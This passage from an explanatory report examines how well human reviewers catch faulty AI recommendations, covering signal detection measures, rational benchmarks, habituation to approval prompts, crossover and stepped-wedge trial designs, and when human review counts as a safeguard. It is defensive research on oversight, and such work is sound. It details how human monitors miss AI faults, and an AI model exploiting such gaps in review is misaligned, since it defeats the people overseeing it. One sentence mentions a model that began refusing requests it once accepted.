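Reviewers in the first row have become better at detecting faults. Those in the last row reject recommendations at random, but the researchers would still report a 15-point improvement.

### When accuracy rises without better detection

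Overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the listings so that a quarter of its advice was wrong. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or both.

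Participants with the plainest display judged 61.8% of the prices correctly, and those with the fullest judged 66.9% correctly. But the group with the fullest display rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, against 43.8%) and less of the correct advice (22.6%, against 32.2%). By the formulas, sensitivity is 0.31 for the plainest display and 0.38 for the fullest, while the criterion rises from 0.31 to 0.56. If each decision is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity runs from about −0.2 to +0.3, so a modest improvement is possible. Most of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more advice from a system that was usually right, and participants who accepted all of it would have scored 75%.

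The three interventions in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reduced overreliance but did not generally improve participants' judgment. In some conditions, participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

Signal detection analysis can also change how we interpret a method's success. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. This procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving advice, which Berger and colleagues attribute mainly to people being poor at telling correct advice from incorrect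 advice.

Their own averages suggest a difference in caution more than in error detection. When people who received advice disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. In such disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time if it was right and 53% if it was wrong. Those figures imply similar sensitivity, 0.43 for people who received advice and 0.48 for the second person. The main difference is that the second person agreed with the AI far more often, and the AI was right in most disagreements.

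### Recommendations and evidence thresholds

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether AI recommendations change how much evidence people require before reaching a conclusion. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading clues. Participants completed ten trials with feedback and ten without. They were randomly assigned to five groups. One group worked alone, and the other four had different kinds of help based on GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time.

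A hit here means reporting a theme that is present. A lower criterion therefore means greater readiness to report a theme, whatever the AI recommends. The criterion for people working alone was estimated at 1.16, and the other groups differed from it as follows:

| Help from the AI | Difference in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation, explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
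| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 |

Each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. The groups did not differ detectably in sensitivity or overall accuracy. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, a shift from 1.16 to 0.97 would raise the share of present themes they find from 25% to 32%, and the share of absent themes they wrongly report from 5% to 7%.

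Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower people's evidence thresholds, while exploring the evidence without a recommendation preserves them. The first conclusion is well supported for this task. The second is weaker, because the interval for the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation includes a shift as large as the one a plain recommendation produced.

They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. People with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but knowledge did not predict their criterion, or decision threshold. This shows that experts and novices had similar thresholds, but susceptibility is how far a recommendation moves a person's threshold. The "experts" were also lay participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle, so the finding is weak evidence about radiologists or auditors.

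People working alone were very reluctant to report a theme, and recommendations moved them closer to a neutral criterion of zero. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but whether it made people's judgments worse depends on how often themes are present and how much each kind of error matters.

### What participants need to know

The best criterion depends on costs and benefits, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains. For the reviewers, if correct decisions cost nothing, it is:

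best c = (1 / d′) × ln[(correct recommendations / faulty recommendations) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If 10% of recommendations are faulty, the criterion of reviewers without the prompt (0.77) is best when a miss is about four times as harmful as a false alarm, and that of reviewers with the prompt (0.39) is best when a miss is about six times as harmful. At this fault rate, the prompt leads reviewers to catch 1.5 more faults and reject 7.2 more correct recommendations for every 100 they review, so it is worth using if a miss is more than 4.8 times as harmful as a false alarm.

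A reviewer who knows neither the fault rate nor the costs has to guess them. Two reviewers who guess differently will set different thresholds, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues more generally that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision.

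Participants need a well-defined decision problem. They must know their options, the possible outcomes, how each choice will be scored under each outcome, and enough about how the information on the screen relates to the outcomes. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a perfectly rational person who understood everything provided could identify the best choice. They then compare participants' choices with that one, rather than with the choice that turned out to be right. Carrying an umbrella when rain is likely is a good decision even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts a faulty recommendation is overreliant by definition, but may have made the best decision the evidence allowed.

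Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, a best decision could in principle be defined, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition, and only seven scored decisions by the same rule used to reward participants.

In the car-price experiment, showing separate verdicts made people more likely to accept the AI's advice mainly when the two verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. But agreement between two assessments is usually a reason for confidence, and a participant who did not know how the listings were chosen had no reason to ignore the agreement. Participants also received a fixed payment, which gave them no guidance about how to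 weigh the two kinds of error.

Hullman and colleagues argue that vague instructions don't reproduce the goals people have at work. Each participant has to invent a goal, and researchers then cannot separate poor decisions from different interpretations of the task. This is their reply to the possible objection that a fully specified experiment is less realistic because real overseers rarely know the fault rate or exactly how bad each mistake would be.

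Their argument limits claims about the quality of decisions but leaves causal claims intact. They accept that a randomised experiment can show that AI advice changed accuracy even if participants never learned the scoring rule. The approval prompt's effects of 15 and 8 points would also stand, and a company could apply its own costs to them. But researchers could not conclude that reviewers without the prompt were irrationally trusting.

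### Comparing people with a rational benchmark

When the decision problem is well defined, researchers can calculate the best attainable score and ask why people fall short of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 cases the evidence favours the AI, and it is right in 48 of them. In the other 40 it is right in only 12. Someone who always followed the AI would get 60 right and someone who never did would get 40, so the baseline is the better score, 60. A rational person would follow the AI in the first 60 cases and reject its answer in the other 40, getting 48 + 28 = 76 right. Judging case by case can therefore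 add at most 16 correct answers to the baseline.

Now suppose that participants follow the AI in 70 cases and get 62 right. A rational person who also had to follow it 70 times would choose all 60 of the favourable cases and ten others, and would get 72 right. The participants' shortfall of 14 then has two parts:

reliance loss = (76 − 72) / 16 = 25%

discrimination loss = (72 − 62) / 16 = 62.5%

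These participants follow the AI too often, but getting them to follow it less often would recover at most four correct answers, whereas helping them choose the right cases in which to follow it would recover ten.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to improve performance because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. The main calculation overstates how well a rational person could do because it treats the observed outcomes as predictable, but they report that their conclusions held under a more cautious calculation that grouped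 similar cases.

Hullman and colleagues further divide losses by the step at which they arise. People may start with wrong beliefs about how common faults are, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from what they read, or choose badly given what they believe. Separating these errors usually takes extra measurements, such as asking people, before they decide, how likely they think a fault is. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of these errors.

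### Assumptions and limits

Calculating d′ from one pair of rates assumes that faulty and correct recommendations vary equally in how suspicious they look. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) give an example in which the standard deviation is 1.5 times as large when the target is present. A true sensitivity of 1.18 then appears as 1.33 for a person with a strict criterion and 0.67 for one with a lenient criterion. Across 11 visual detection datasets, they estimated average ratios of about 1.4 to 1.5.

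The approval prompt made the criterion more lenient, so this error could hide a real improvement. If faulty recommendations vary 1.5 times as much as correct ones, sensitivity calculated from the same four percentages rises from 0.71 to 0.87, on a scale adjusted for the unequal spread. Researchers can estimate the ratio by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision. Miyoshi and colleagues show that response times can often replace these confidence ratings, but here the prompt itself delays every approval.

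Another problem is that averaging rates across people can make sensitivity look lower than it is. Suppose every reviewer has a sensitivity of 1, but half reject 93% of faulty and 69% of correct recommendations, while the other half reject 31% and 7%. The average rates are 62% and 38%, which give a sensitivity of only 0.62. A prompt that brought everyone to the same threshold would seem to improve detection even if nobody got better at it. Berger and colleagues averaged participants' rates within most of their datasets before applying the formulas, so the figures calculated from their results may have the same problem. Hierarchical models, such as the one in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*, can estimate individual differences along with the group average, but each person has to judge enough faulty and correct recommendations.

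Experiments also contain far more faults than most workplaces. The AI was wrong in 25% of the car-price cases and 30% of the word puzzles. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people looking for cancerous blood cells missed more of them when they were rarer. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the percentage. A majority vote among seven people raised the miss rate, because the typical person already missed more of the cancerous images than they caught. A criterion measured with frequent faults may therefore greatly overestimate how often reviewers will reject rare ones.

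d′ and c describe behaviour but don't identify its psychological cause, although Berger and colleagues call them "cognitive mechanisms". A lower criterion could reflect lower trust, irritation with the wait, fear of blame or a belief that faults are common. Epping and colleagues attribute the effect of rarity to biases in both how people evaluate evidence and how they respond to it. Higher sensitivity could come from more time, better evidence or greater effort. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by calculating d′ and c for each randomised version of the prompt, including the one that hides the recommendation during the wait.

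## Effects that change with repeated use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, but a reviewer at work might see the approval prompt thousands of times. At first, a 20-second wait and a stated error rate may lead the reviewer to look again at the evidence, but a month later the reviewer may spend the wait reading email. Other reviewers may get better with practice, because the extra checking teaches them where faults tend to be. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs about an AI system as they use it, notes that researchers still have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use.

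Few trials test for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials published since 2023 that compared people's decisions with and without help from an algorithm. Participants in all of them used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after researchers removed the algorithm. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials, and one person checked the details it extracted, so the counts are approximate.

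### When one decision affects the next

The two potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are enough if each reviewer either always sees the prompt or never does. But researchers sometimes randomise each decision separately, so the same reviewer sees the prompt on some recommendations and not on others. The reviewer's third decision may then depend on whether the prompt appeared on the first two recommendations. Statisticians call this interference between decisions, and the usual analysis assumes there is none. With interference, the third decision has eight potential outcomes, one for each way the prompt could be shown or withheld across the three recommendations.

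Imai and other researchers used this kind of design in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judge saw an algorithm's risk score for even-numbered cases only. Comparing even and odd cases gives the effect of the score if seeing it in one case does not change how the judge handles the others.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this assumption is doubtful, and that researchers' own choices can affect how readily a judge follows the algorithm. They model the chance that a judge follows a recommendation that conflicts with the judge's own view, and consider three kinds of experience that could change it:

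| What the judge sees more often | Effect on the judge | Choice that researchers make |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Follows them more, because people like to decide cases in a consistent way | Share of cases with a score |
| High-risk warnings | Follows them less, because a judge can act on only so many | Score that triggers a warning |
| The algorithm's mistakes | Follows it less, because trust falls | Accuracy of the algorithm |

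Suppose that following every score would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that judges follow 40% of the recommendations they disagree with when they have seen hardly any scores, 80% when they see a score in every case, and a steadily rising share in between. Using scores in every case would then raise the detention rate by 16 points (80% of 20). A trial that showed scores in a random half of cases would find an effect of only 12 points, because judges would follow 60% of those recommendations.

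Fatigue from too many warnings has the opposite effect. If the judge followed 80% of conflicting recommendations at first but only 60% once every case had a score, the trial would show 14 points and the court would get 12. Researchers who don't know which habit is stronger cannot tell whether their estimate is too high or too low.

Raji and Liu propose randomising judges as well as cases, for example by giving some judges scores in every case and others in none. In their example, two judges are identical apart from their cases. Real judges differ in other ways too, so a trial would need many of them.

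The Dane County researchers tested for interference and found no clear sign of it. But according to Raji and Liu, the Dane County test reordered the cases, and in any order the judge still saw scores in about half of them. Such a test might detect an effect of one case on the next, but it could not detect an effect of the overall share of cases with scores.

Raji and Liu also used the trial's data to simulate several judges with these habits. Changing how the scores were divided among the judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because the habits were assumed in the simulation, the results show how much interference could matter, but not whether the real judge behaved this way.

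### The prompt at first use and after thirty sessions

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that together describe how a treatment's impact changes with repeated use. In their framework, the treatment is seeing an algorithm's recommendation. In the approval-prompt example, everyone sees the AI's recommendation and the treatment is the prompt, but the same comparisons apply.

Suppose a company follows its reviewers for thirty sessions, and in session 30 they accept faulty recommendations at these rates:

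| Sessions 1 to 29 | Session 30 | Faulty recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | No prompt | 60% |
| No prompt | Prompt | 45% |
| Prompt | Prompt | 56% |
| Prompt | No prompt | 63% |

The four effects in session 30 are:

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Prompt in every session, against never | 56 − 60 = −4 points |
| Immediate | Prompt for the first time, against never | 45 − 60 = −15 points |
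| Habituation | Prompt in every session, against for the first time | 56 − 45 = +11 points |
| Skilling | Prompt just removed, against never | 63 − 60 = +3 points |

The 45% cancels when the immediate and habituation effects are added, so:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

−4 = −15 + 11

By session 30, habituation has removed almost three quarters of the prompt's benefit, so a one-session experiment would have led the company to expect nearly four times as much protection as the prompt still provides.

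These figures do not show why the benefit faded. Reviewers may have stopped reading the prompt, or come to trust the AI after weeks of mostly good recommendations. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out. When a benefit fades, they recommend considering refresher training or offering the help only on the decisions where people need it most. If a treatment does harm at first and helps later, people may need to practise before they handle real cases.

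The skilling effect is how having had the treatment changes people's decisions, for better or worse, once they no longer have it. Wang and Baiocchi propose using it to measure whether AI assistance erodes human skill. Here it is slightly harmful, perhaps because reviewers had come to rely on the prompt to tell them when to be careful. It also matters to a company thinking of dropping the prompt. In session 30, removing the prompt would raise acceptance by 7 points, from 56% to 63%, even though having the prompt lowers acceptance by only 4 points compared with never having had it.

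All four comparisons use the same session. Comparing the prompt's effect in session 1 with its effect in session 30 would not isolate habituation, because the immediate effect can also change. For example, reviewers who have never seen the prompt may get better at finding faults through practice, so the prompt would help them less. Suppose the effect, measured against reviewers who never saw the prompt, was −15 points in session 1 and −4 in session 30, but −9 for reviewers who first saw the prompt in session 30. Habituation would account for 5 of the 11 points lost, and the weaker immediate effect for the other 6. To separate the two, researchers need a group that first sees the prompt late in the trial.

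Habituation can also bias a trial that randomises each decision. Suppose the prompt's effect fades in proportion to how often reviewers see it, from −15 points when it is new to −4 when it appears on every recommendation. If it appears on a random half of recommendations, reviewers habituate half as far and the effect settles at −9.5 points, more than twice the benefit the company would get from using the prompt every time.

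Wang and Baiocchi derive this kind of error for three simple models of behaviour, in which people defer to the algorithm more as they use it, follow it less after seeing it make mistakes, or get better at telling its good advice from its bad. In all three, the estimate from a long trial leaves out a share of the habituation effect equal to the share of decisions made without the treatment. A trial that randomises each decision would therefore understate the benefit of a tool that people gradually learn to use well. The models also assume that earlier exposure does not change what people do when the treatment is absent. If it does, for example because reviewers remember the error rate when the prompt doesn't appear, the comparison is biased in another way.

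### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, which is already familiar to staff at many hospitals, groups start a treatment at different times. The double version adds groups that begin with the treatment and stop at different times, plus one group that always has it and one that never does.

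The table shows how 400 reviewers might be divided in a four-week trial of the prompt. The group sizes come from Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which aims to keep the combined error in the four effects as small as possible in the worst case:

| Group | Weeks with the prompt | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 71 |
| Always | 1 to 4 | 60 |
| Start in week 2 | 2 to 4 | 48 |
| Start in week 3 | 3 and 4 | 51 |
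| Start in week 4 | 4 | 58 |
| Stop after week 1 | 1 | 34 |
| Stop after week 2 | 1 and 2 | 36 |
| Stop after week 3 | 1 to 3 | 42 |

In week 4, the global effect is the difference between the "always" and "never" groups. The immediate effect is the difference between reviewers who start that week and the "never" group, and habituation is the difference between the "always" group and those new starters. The skilling effect is the difference between reviewers who have just lost the prompt and the "never" group. Because reviewers were randomly assigned to groups, none of these comparisons requires an assumption about how habits form. Earlier weeks have more data, because reviewers who will start later still count as "never" and those who will stop later still count as "always".

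The double wedge gives a less precise estimate of the global effect in week 4 because only 131 of the 400 reviewers contribute to it. If acceptance rates vary by 20 points within each group, as in the earlier calculations, the 95% interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate, compared with about 4 points if half the reviewers always had the prompt and half never did. With an estimated global effect of −4 points and habituation of +11, the double wedge would give intervals of about −11 to +3 and +4 to +18. The company would know that the prompt had lost some of its effect, but not whether any was left.

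Wang and Baiocchi ran simulations to see when the double wedge estimates the average global effect more accurately than randomising each decision, counting both bias and noise. In the model of growing deference, the number of decision-makers needed depended on how much constant use raised the chance of agreeing with the algorithm. If it added 20 percentage points, the double wedge was more accurate with more than about 175 decision-makers. The threshold rose to about 830 for an increase of 10 points and about 3,700 for 5 points. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. When a trial is small and the habit is weak, randomising each decision may therefore give a more accurate average despite its bias. But that design can't be used to estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions about how people's behaviour changes.

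A company that only wants to know whether the prompt still works after a month does not need the double wedge. It can assign half its reviewers to the prompt for the whole month and analyze the last week separately. It should also record who leaves, because if the prompt leads impatient reviewers to quit, the result can be as biased as if researchers had excluded people who failed a check.

The double wedge assumes that reviewers do not influence one another, which is hard to believe if people who have just lost the prompt sit beside people who still have it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites in such cases. Their framework also assumes that the AI system does not change during the trial.

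### Giving each person both conditions

In 65 of the 274 trials, each participant worked under more than one condition, in a randomly assigned order. In the simplest version for the approval prompt, every reviewer would work one session with the prompt and one without, and a random half would start with it. Psychologists call varying the order this way counterbalancing. Because each reviewer is compared with themselves, stable differences between reviewers, such as a tendency to defer to machines, add less noise, and the study needs fewer people.

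The difficulty is carryover from the first session to the second. Suppose reviewers accept faulty recommendations at these rates:

| Order | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt, then prompt | 60% | 45% |
| Prompt, then no prompt | 45% | 52% |

The prompt's effect is −15 points in the first session (45 − 60) but only −7 in the second (45 − 52), perhaps because reviewers who have lost the prompt still remember the error rate. Pooling the sessions gives −11. Counterbalancing corrects for tiredness that affects everyone equally. If tiredness added 5 points to both rates in the second session, the difference would still be −7. But counterbalancing does not correct for carryover that is stronger in one direction than the other.

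Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, list the assumptions behind counterbalancing. Carryover must be the same on average in both directions, so that it cancels. The first session must not change people in other ways that affect the second, and the passage of time must change results equally with and without the treatment. In their hypothetical example of what can go wrong, patients who start on an opioid painkiller suffer withdrawal when they switch to the placebo. If the withdrawal is bad enough, an effective painkiller appears to cause pain.

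With only two orders, the data cannot show whether carryover occurred. The 52% in the table might mean that reviewers remembered the error rate, or that everyone had become better at spotting faults by the second session, so the prompt added less. Jiang and Ding (2026), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, prove that researchers can estimate only the first session's effect without bias unless they make further assumptions.

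They show that adding two groups solves the problem, one that sees the prompt in both sessions and one that never sees it. If reviewers who never see the prompt accept 60% in the second session, the fall to 52% among those who saw it only in the first is carryover, and the prompt's effect on people seeing it for the first time is still −15 points. The four groups form a double wedge with two periods. Ho and Min similarly recommend randomising everyone again before the second session, whatever condition they had in the first.

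Another common remedy is a washout period, or break between sessions. This works well for a drug that leaves the body, but Jiang and Ding warn that learning and adaptation can outlast the break. For example, a reviewer who has learned the AI's error rate is unlikely to forget it between sessions. Ho and Min also suggest comparing the effects in the two sessions and treating a difference as a warning sign. However, small studies can rarely tell a real difference from chance, and similar effects may hide biases that offset each other. Researchers who suspect carryover can analyze only the first session, but they then lose the precision they chose the design for. The crossover design for studying mediation also depends on the absence of carryover.

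Merely asking a question can affect later responses. Ho and Min cite an experiment in which Americans learned that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the federal budget. The estimated effect on their opinion of aid spending differed substantially depending on whether they had given an opinion before learning the figure. A study that measures trust before and after an intervention could have the same problem.

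### When an operator decides who gets a prompt

Many AI systems log everything users do, and these logs might be a cheaper way to study repeated use. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tracks trust during a conversation. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps. At each step, the software estimated the user's trust, mainly from whether they accepted the chatbot's answer, and compared it with an estimate of how trustworthy the chatbot was. If the gap was too large, the user saw a standard warning or reassurance. A hidden operator could also send the chatbot a prompt to correct a mistake or explain its answer.

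When users trusted the chatbot too much by this measure, the warning alone left their estimated trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. When the operator also sent a prompt, estimated trust changed on 19 of 21 steps across the whole study, rising on 14 and falling on 5. These counts alone do not establish that prompts, but not warnings, affect trust.

But the operator chose when to send the prompts, and 8 of the 21 came within two steps of a fall in trust. Trust may recover by itself after one bad answer. Suppose it rises on 70% of steps that follow a fall and on 30% of other steps, whether or not the operator sends a prompt. If 8 of 21 prompted steps and one in ten unprompted steps follow a fall, trust will rise on about 45% of prompted steps and 34% of unprompted ones. The prompts would seem to raise trust because prompted steps followed falls more often, when trust was more likely to rise anyway.

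When users trusted the chatbot too much, corrections narrowed the gap between their trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness score on all six occasions. This is one of the clearest patterns in the logs, but the operator's scoring explains it more simply. The operator recorded each correction as evidence that the chatbot was trustworthy, which raised its score and narrowed the gap even if the user's trust did not fall, and on three of the six occasions the user's estimated trust rose. A longer log would not solve either problem, because the operator would still choose when to step in and how to score each correction.

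Ding and colleagues did not aim to establish causes, and they say randomising the type and timing of prompts would remove the selection effect. At each step where a prompt made sense, the software could decide at random whether to send one. Prompted and unprompted steps would then be equally likely to follow a fall in trust. Researchers could compare what users did next, preferably by counting the wrong answers users accepted instead of relying on the trust estimate.

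That comparison would show the average effect of one more prompt on the next decision, for users who get prompts about half the time. Each prompt might still affect later steps, so the result could poorly predict the effect of a chatbot that sent one at every opportunity. To predict that effect, researchers would also have to randomise users to different rates of prompting, as Raji and Liu propose for judges.

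## Which safety decisions each kind of evidence can support

A company deciding what to do with the approval prompt, or a legislature considering whether to require one, needs different evidence for different decisions:

| Decision | Most useful evidence | Does it matter how the prompt works? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the prompt as tested | Total effects on faulty and correct recommendations, among similar reviewers | No |
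| Choose a cheaper version | A randomised comparison of the cheaper version with the full one | Only for deciding which versions to test |
| Move it to another AI system, task or workforce | A new trial, or separate effects for each kind of reviewer and fault | Yes, if there is no new trial |
| Count human review as a safeguard | The share of faults that reviewers miss, with an upper limit | Only for judging which faults the figure covers |
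| Write a requirement into law | Trials in many settings, or a test of each company's results | Yes for a rule about design, no for a rule about results |

### Adopting the prompt as tested

The total effects are enough for this decision if the participants resemble the company's staff and the trial is long enough to show whether the effects fade with use.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Kelly and colleagues (2026), offers 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly give some people access to AI. Most of them apply equally well to a trial of the prompt. They suggest that researchers state each claim using a template that names the population, the treatment, the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period, and that has no place for a claim about trust. For the prompt, the claim would be that showing it to these reviewers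 for one session lowered their acceptance of faulty recommendations by 15 points compared with no prompt.

For new causal claims, Kelly and colleagues want a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. They argue that early studies set precedents in a young field, and that researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. They also cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones. Keeping the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect under the stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants. A trial of the full prompt would need about 95 reviewers instead of 60, and a trial of adding the sentence to the wait about 850 instead of 500.

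This threshold makes more sense for a finding that other researchers will build on than for a company choosing between two screens. If the sentence takes almost no effort to add and does no apparent harm, a p-value of 0.03 is a fair reason to include it. A strict threshold can also work against safety by making evidence of harm easier to dismiss. Kelly and colleagues reduce this risk by treating p-values as a matter of degree and asking researchers to report all harms, whether or not they are statistically significant.

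The guidelines protect the estimate of the total effect by making the main analysis a comparison of all participants in their assigned groups. But they also let researchers exclude people who fail attention checks or perform badly, as long as they register the rules in advance and report results with and without the exclusions. The guidelines contain no warning that a registered exclusion can still bias the comparison if the treatment affects who is excluded.

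Another guideline is to report results with and without controlling for the time people spend on the task. In a trial of the prompt, controlling for time would be a mistake, just as controlling for trust would be, because the prompt also changes how long reviewers take.

### Choosing a cheaper version

Suppose the company wants to cut the wait from 20 seconds to 10. It now has to show that the shorter wait is not much worse, using what researchers call a non-inferiority trial. The company first decides how much protection it could accept losing, say 3 percentage points. It then checks whether the 95% confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

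Such a trial needs about 1,400 reviewers to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 3 points, assuming the two waits work equally well and results vary as in the earlier calculations. With 100 reviewers, the interval would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate, so the company could find "no significant difference" even if half the prompt's benefit had been lost.

The company can't run a trial of this size for every possible wait, wording and layout, so it helps to know how the prompt works. If reviewers use the 20-second wait to look at the evidence, shortening it is risky, but placing the key document beside the approval button might save time without losing protection. If the wait mainly irritates people, moving the document will make little difference. Experiments that add or remove parts of the prompt can narrow the list of designs to consider.

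A wrong theory does limited damage at this stage, because although it may lead the company to test a poor candidate, the trial will show that the candidate is poor. If the company instead relies on a wrong theory to introduce the cheaper version without a trial, it can end up with a prompt that no longer works.

Kelly and colleagues encourage researchers to study mechanisms by writing down, before collecting data, how they expect the treatment to change behaviour and how that behaviour should change the outcome, and by recording and interviewing participants. They caution that a trial does not establish a mechanism unless researchers test it with "mediator designs or process measures". But trust ratings and checking times are process measures, and the guidelines include no warning that such measures may share unmeasured causes with the outcome. A team could therefore follow all 33 guidelines,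 regress acceptance on trust, and report an indirect effect that does not exist.

### Moving the prompt to another AI system, task or workforce

A change of workforce is sometimes simple to allow for. Suppose the prompt lowers acceptance of faulty recommendations by 20 points among new reviewers and 10 points among experienced ones. The trial had equal numbers of each, so the average was 15. In an office where 80% of reviewers are experienced, the expected effect is:

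0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × (−10) = −12 points

This calculation assumes that reviewers in the new office respond to the prompt like reviewers in the trial with the same level of experience. It fails if the offices also differ in something else that changes the prompt's effect, such as how many cases each reviewer must finish per hour. Researchers can use a theory of how the prompt works to decide which characteristics to measure before random assignment. For example, if the prompt works by giving people time to check, workload is an obvious characteristic to measure.

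A new AI system is harder to allow for, because nobody in the trial saw its faults. Suppose half the faults in the original trial were obvious and half were subtle, and the prompt lowered acceptance by 25 points for obvious faults and 5 for subtle ones. If only a tenth of the new system's faults are obvious, the expected effect is:

0.1 × (−25) + 0.9 × (−5) = −7 points

If the prompt works by giving reviewers time to check, it may help less with better AI systems, which may leave fewer faults that a person can find in 20 seconds. If it only makes reviewers more cautious, it might work as well on subtle faults as on obvious ones, but as faults became rarer, reviewers would reject more correct recommendations for each extra fault they caught. If reviewers respond in the same way when only 1% of recommendations are faulty, the prompt leads them to catch 0.15 more faults per 100 recommendations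 and reject 7.9 more correct ones. It is then worth using only if missing a fault is more than about 53 times as harmful as rejecting a correct recommendation, compared with 4.8 times when 10% are faulty.

Researchers who run human experiments for AI governance face similar problems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of "human uplift studies", which measure how much access to AI changes what people can do. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed concerned possible misuse, for example in biology or cybersecurity. Uplift studies don't measure whether people catch an AI's mistakes, but their results are just as hard to transfer.

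One researcher studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit real attackers. A second researcher found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, because the provider had changed it. An update like this can bias the comparison between groups in a trial if it reaches some participants before others. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. A third researcher pointed out that repeating a study with the same people six months later might give a different result, because they would be more familiar with AI.

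The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company. The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, because no single study can settle whether a system is safe.

A trial can also go out of date before it ends. In February 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR published a researcher's personal lessons from a trial with the research group Active Site, during which four new frontier models launched. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted basic molecular biology tasks in a laboratory, some with AI systems and others with only the internet. AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks together.

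The researcher still considers such trials worthwhile, and suggests running them about twice a year to check whether quicker tests of each new model predict what people can do with it. This would make sense only when a company can reverse a model's release. If a trial reveals a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the researcher considered a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

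The company with the approval prompt could similarly run a full trial once or twice a year and give its reviewers a small set of planted faults after each update to the AI system. If the small tests agreed with the full trials over several updates, the company would have some reason to rely on the small tests between full trials. It would also need to be able to take riskier cases away from the AI system if a later trial went badly.

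Researchers should also ask which way an unrepresentative trial is likely to err. In the biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although doing so might have helped them solve problems. Inexperienced users can make a dangerous AI system look safer than it is. In oversight trials, the greater danger is that participants who know researchers are watching may be unusually alert, which would make human review look more reliable than it will be in practice.

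### Counting human review as a safeguard

If the company wants to let the AI system handle riskier cases because a person reviews each one, it needs to know what share of faults reviewers miss. The difference between experimental groups does not measure this. A prompt that cuts the miss rate from 60% to 45% has the same effect, in percentage points, as one that cuts it from 16% to 1%, but reviewers catch nearly all faults only with the second prompt.

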